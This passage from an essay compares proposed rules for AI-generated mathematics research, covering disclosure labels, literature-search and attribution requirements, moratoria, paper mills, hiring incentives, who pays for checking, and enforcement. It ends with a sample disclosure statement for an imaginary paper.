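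The declaration mentions that the American Mathematical Society, the Society for Industrial and Applied Mathematics and the International Mathematical Union's publishing committee have produced related material. William Kretschmer, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, wants journals and conferences to go further and make detailed disclosure compulsory. He begins *On AI Disclosures* (Kretschmer, 2026) with a two-sentence disclosure of his own, which is much more informative than "the author used AI". It says that a model helped him find examples and legal precedents, assemble the bibliography, and find words he could define but not recall, but that he wrote all the text.

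### Labels for autonomy and novelty

Google DeepMind researchers have proposed a short label for AI-assisted results. In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (2026), Tony Feng and colleagues combine a letter for who did the work with a number for how much the result matters:

| Letter | Who did the work | Number | Significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | Mainly people, with some help from AI | 0 | Negligible novelty |
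| C | People and AI in collaboration | 1 | Minor novelty |
| A | Essentially AI alone | 2 | Publishable research |
| | | 3 | Major advance |
| | | 4 | Landmark breakthrough |

A routine lemma that a model proved by itself would be A1, and an ordinary research paper written jointly with a model would be C2. The team also proposes a card that records the important exchanges between the people and the model.

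Such labels would have made Kevin Weil's announcement about the ten Erdős problems harder to misread, because someone would have had to decide whether an already published solution could count as new. The letter is easier to assign honestly than the number. Feng's team had to lower its count of new Erdős solutions after further searching, so a novelty label written on the day of release may be wrong for reasons nobody could have known then. A date on the label would help, and so would the name of someone outside the company who agreed with it.

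Authors also have reasons to report the wrong letter. A mathematician applying for jobs may prefer H to C, while a company advertising its model will prefer A. The dispute over how much OpenAI's staff contributed to the Navier–Stokes proof was in effect about whether it deserved an A or a C, and only the prompts and the record of staff decisions could settle that.

### Refusing to take part

Some mathematicians think that better documentation would only make the companies' conduct look respectable. The Association for Human Mathematics (2026) announced its formation the day after the medallists' letter. Its members publicly promise not to work for AI companies or publish AI-generated text. They can also promise not to use AI in their core mathematical work. The association is preparing policies on teaching, hiring and journals.

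The Association for Human Mathematics argues that mathematical progress depends on expertise people gain by writing and thinking carefully, so automating that work weakens the field even if every theorem is right. Disclosure would not answer this objection, because even a fully labelled and cited AI proof would have deprived somebody of the experience of finding it.

The members' promise amounts to a voluntary moratorium on publishing AI-written proofs. The advisory group has asked for a narrower one, in which companies would stop testing advanced problems on internal models that other researchers cannot use. This would give students more time with problems they have already started, and it would end a race in which only the companies know how strong their models are. But the group does not define "advanced problem". A company could also comply by releasing its model, after which thousands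 of people could use it to write proofs.

Andreas Thom opposes a general ban, although he has good reason to be angry with OpenAI. *AI and Mathematical Research*, by Alfes, Nikolaus and Thom, argues that blanket bans will not stop the development permanently and may push it out of sight. Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis six weeks after OpenAI's October release, so a pause by OpenAI alone would not have stopped AI from proving it. A moratorium would need agreement among several competing companies and a way to detect cheating, and no proposal has explained how to get either.

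### The proposals side by side

| Proposal | Who has to act | Main requirement | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leiden Declaration | Authors, societies, funders, governments, companies | Disclose tools, search for sources, admit gaps in attribution, publish in peer-reviewed venues | None |
| Medallists' letter | Companies, mathematicians, society | Address the conflict between solving problems and understanding them | None |
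| AGMAI | Companies | Search and cite, publish prompts and failures, use a neutral repository, pay for understanding | None |
| OpenAI's October approach | OpenAI | Ask outside experts to organise the study and release of results | None |
| arXiv | People who submit papers | Report AI use and check its output | One-year ban, then peer review before posting |
| Journals and conferences | People who submit papers | Disclose AI use | Rejection, correction or retraction |
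| Google DeepMind's labels | Anyone announcing a result | State how autonomous and how new it is | None |
| Association for Human Mathematics | Its members | Refuse company jobs and AI-generated text | A broken public promise |
| Alfes and colleagues | Researchers, institutions and AI providers | Protect unpublished research by default | None |

### Would a rule have caught the missing method?

Disclosure alone did not prevent the sphere-packing manuscript from omitting a reference to Cohn and Miller's 2016 paper, as OpenAI had said that its model found the proof. ArXiv's ban on invented references would not have applied either, because the complaint was about a missing reference.

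The literature search that the advisory group requested would have prevented the omission if somebody had done it properly. The request covers even ideas that a model reached independently, so OpenAI would only have needed to find Cohn and Miller's paper, not to know whether Astra had learned the step from it.

A rule to "search the literature" is too vague to audit, because a company could run one search per manuscript and claim to have complied. A better rule would require the company to list the steps that the paper presents as important, search for each under the names of the method and the problem, and publish the queries with their dates. At three steps per result, 372 results would need 1,116 sets of searches. A model could run them overnight, and a critic could quickly see whether an obvious query was missing.

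Even this would miss sources that use different words, such as the 1981 remark that answered Erdős Problem 1089. Leiden's requirement to admit incomplete attribution is more useful in these cases. If OpenAI had written that it did not know where the decisive step in its quantum proof came from, specialists in neighbouring fields would have known what to look for, and Henry Yuen would not have had to make the appeal.

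The repository rule would have helped after publication, because Stephen Miller's note could have appeared beside the paper the same day in a repository with comments. Marco Trombetti, of the University of Naples, has built a site for this purpose. *ProofForum* (Trombetti, 2026) describes it as a place where mathematicians can examine, correct and attribute AI-generated proofs in public.

### Would a rule have protected the private chats?

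Nobody has shown that OpenAI's models used Thom's conversations or Tristan Buckmaster's. A useful rule would have excluded that possibility or let others check it.

Publishing the prompts would reveal a hint that staff typed in, but nothing about the model's training. Having the mathematicians disclose their tools would not help, because it was their work that was at risk. Leiden opposes the use of authors' material for training without consent, but its specific advice concerns publishing agreements, and an author talking to a chatbot has no publisher to negotiate for them.

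Alfes, Nikolaus and Thom include among their nine principles that unpublished research "must be protected by default" and that no one may exploit privileged access to other people's research information. For a chatbot, default protection would mean that a company trains on a mathematician's conversations only if the mathematician agrees beforehand. Thom switched training off only after months of discussion. If the setting had been off from the start, none of those earlier conversations would have been eligible for training, and OpenAI could have answered the question by pointing to the setting.

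Customers would still have to trust the company to obey the rules. An auditor with access to the training records could check whether it did, but none of the mathematicians' proposals would create such a role. The training-data summaries that EU law requires do not list individual conversations.

The rumour that started OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes is easier to address. The advisory group wants every release to explain how AI came to be used on that particular problem, as OpenAI did for Navier–Stokes. Without that explanation, Buckmaster and Alpöge would have had even less information, so it makes sense to make such disclosures a general practice.

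### Would a rule have stopped hundreds of unchecked papers?

The advisory group's requests would not have stopped the October release. The group asks for results as soon as possible, and where a Lean proof would take too long, it accepts an honest statement of what remains unchecked. OpenAI gave such a statement. The group had a good reason to favour speed, because mathematicians had feared that a company might withhold solutions while others wasted time on the same problems, but the release left outsiders with a large number of papers to check.

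Peer review before release would have stopped it, but with two referees for each manuscript, journals would have needed 1,444 reports. Editors were already receiving more AI proofs than they could handle, so the reviews might have taken years or displaced papers by people who need publications to get a job.

A stricter rule about Lean looks more promising, though it would do nothing for attribution. It would require a company to hold back any manuscript until a computer had checked its main theorem or a named specialist had read it. The rule has to refer to the main theorem because the Lean code for some manuscripts covers only a corollary. None of the three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew the next day had a Lean proof, so the company would have had to get a specialist to read them first. Going by Kevin Buzzard's count, the rule would have delayed roughly 470 of the 722 manuscripts, but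 the theorem on the zeros of the zeta function could have come out immediately.

OpenAI's shepherds also limit the volume of results, because a company cannot find experts for hundreds of them at once. If each of the 372 October problems had needed a group of five, OpenAI would have had to recruit 1,860 mathematicians.

None of this would restrain people outside the large companies. Eric Dolores-Cuenca, a postdoctoral researcher at Yonsei University, warns of a new kind of paper mill, a business that sells research papers to people who want publications (*A new type of paper mill* (Dolores-Cuenca, 2026)). One program would generate plausible questions in bulk and another would try to answer them. Even at the 9% success rate that OpenAI reported for much harder problems, 1,000 questions would give 90 papers.

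Those papers might be correct, with Lean proofs and genuine references, so they would pass most of the checks above, but nobody would need them and the buyers would not have written them. Amit Harlev, a doctoral student at Cornell, suggests changing what the profession rewards. *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees* (Harlev, 2026) says that hiring committees should state in this year's job advertisements which activities they expect to remain valuable, and then give those activities real weight. If committees stopped counting papers, the mill would have fewer customers. A summit of 32 mathematicians at Harvard in October reached a similar conclusion about incentives. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) also recommends curated repositories and warns that changes to evaluation may temporarily increase the faculty's workload.

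### Who would pay?

Serious checking takes time, and Feng's team found that searching the literature for the Erdős solutions took longer than checking the proofs. Small research groups and amateurs cannot hire specialists for each manuscript, so a rule designed for OpenAI could shut them out.

The new money is modest compared with the work. Tracing the sources and simplifying the argument for the unit-distance paper took nine mathematicians. Dividing the entire $15 million among the 719 October manuscripts that remained after the three withdrawals gives about $20,900 each, and OpenAI's share alone gives about $7,000. The actual amount per manuscript will be lower, because the total includes resources other than cash and has to support other activities.

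It would be reasonable to require more of publishers that release more results. Anyone can search for a method by name and say what they have not checked. Only companies that release results in bulk need to pay for specialists, and they can limit that cost by releasing fewer results.

### Can anyone make a company comply?

The most serious weakness in the proposals is that a company can choose not to comply. Journals can reject its papers and arXiv can ban its employees, but it can still get publicity by publishing on its own website. Advisers can make their advice public, but the company can ignore it. In the October release, for example, OpenAI chose which requests to meet.

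However, companies need expert mathematicians to say that a result matters, and they have wanted those experts' names beside their announcements. Shepherds could make publishing the prompts a condition of their help. Prize committees and journals could refuse to consider a result until it has a proper bibliography. The Association for Human Mathematics uses the same pressure when it tells members to refuse all cooperation, but a conditional refusal gives a company more reason to improve, because the company can gain cooperation by doing so.

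Leiden calls on governments to regulate the industry. A law on the use of customers' unpublished work would be more practical than one on citations. Officials can inspect a company's data practices, but they are poorly placed to decide whether a citation to a 2016 paper is missing.

### Does disclosure punish honest authors?

An academic who discloses that a model found the main idea may get less credit from a hiring committee than a rival who used the same model and didn't disclose it. Because nobody can reliably detect undisclosed use, compulsory disclosure could give an advantage to people who break the rule.

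Qi Guo of Renmin University of China proposes in *Evaluating mathematical merit* (Guo, 2026) that evaluators judging a paper as a human achievement should subtract everything that standard AI tools could have done, even if the author did it by hand. What remains might be the choice of problem or a decisive observation. Authors would then gain nothing by hiding their use of AI, because evaluators would already have discounted the work it could do.

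The proposal is harsh on someone who spent two years on a proof that a model released a month later can write, and evaluators would have to keep revising what counts as standard. They could make it less harsh by judging work according to the tools available when the author did it. Journals can also help by publishing disclosures without letting them affect acceptance, and by penalising only false or missing ones.

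### Do the rules protect mathematics or mathematicians?

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, predicts that the medallists' objections "will not age well". In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), he points out that mathematicians have repeatedly changed their idea of what counts as understanding. They came to accept symbolic calculation and computer-assisted proofs, and the original proof of the classification of finite simple groups is too long for any one person to absorb. In his view, AI-written proofs would be the next step, and a community of readers could work out what they mean.

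That is a good answer to anyone who rejects a proof because a machine wrote it, but a poor one to a request for sources, which Nguyen's community of readers would need to do its work. One way to separate the two kinds of rule is to ask whether a reader who didn't care about the profession would still want the rule. Such a reader would want references, an accurate account of what a computer had checked, and an address for corrections, but would have no use for a ban on AI-generated text or a promise to leave certain problems to students.

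Rules of the latter kind may still be worth having. Kun and Thom could build on the non-sofic proof within three weeks because they had spent years learning the subject, and if a field stops training such people, fewer readers will be able to do that. But this is a prediction about training, and those who make it should support it with evidence about how students learn. The simpler rules about sources and checking, which both Nguyen and the medallists could accept, should not have to wait for that evidence.

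### A model disclosure statement

The statement below is for an imaginary paper by two academics, Ruiz and Becker, who used a commercial model to prove a theorem in discrete geometry. It describes the model's work by function, as Guo recommends. It also gives the model's name and version. Guo would prefer that public statements not advertise a particular product, but the advisory group asks for the name, and readers need the version to repeat the experiment. Ruiz and Becker would fill in the brackets.

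> **Tool and computational resource disclosure.** We chose the problem and suggested looking for a construction over finite fields. [Model and version] found the construction in Section 3 and wrote the first proof of Theorem 1. It succeeded on the fourteenth attempt, after about six hours of computing that cost $90. We rewrote the whole paper. The supplementary files contain all our prompts, the failed attempts and a list of the documents the model opened. The company gave us only a summary of the model's reasoning, which we include. The main new step is Lemma 3.4. On 9 and 10 March we searched for earlier uses of its method under five descriptions, listed in the files, and asked two specialists in coding theory to read it. One of them directed us to [12], where the same averaging argument solves a different problem. We do not know whether the model learned it there. We have found no source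 for the change of variables in Lemma 3.6 and cannot say whether it is new. Ruiz checked Sections 1 to 3 line by line, and Becker checked Section 4. The Lean file proves Theorem 1 but not Corollary 5. Its proof of Lemma 3.4 uses a weaker bound than ours, so Lean has not checked the bound in the text. Becker compared the formal statement of Theorem 1 with the written one. No referee has read the paper yet. We switched off training on our conversations before we began. Our prompts included an unpublished lemma by [name], who gave us permission to use it and whom we credit in Section 2. We are both responsible for the proof and the references. Readers can send corrections or missing sources to Becker at [address]. We will reply and record any changes on the paper's repository page.
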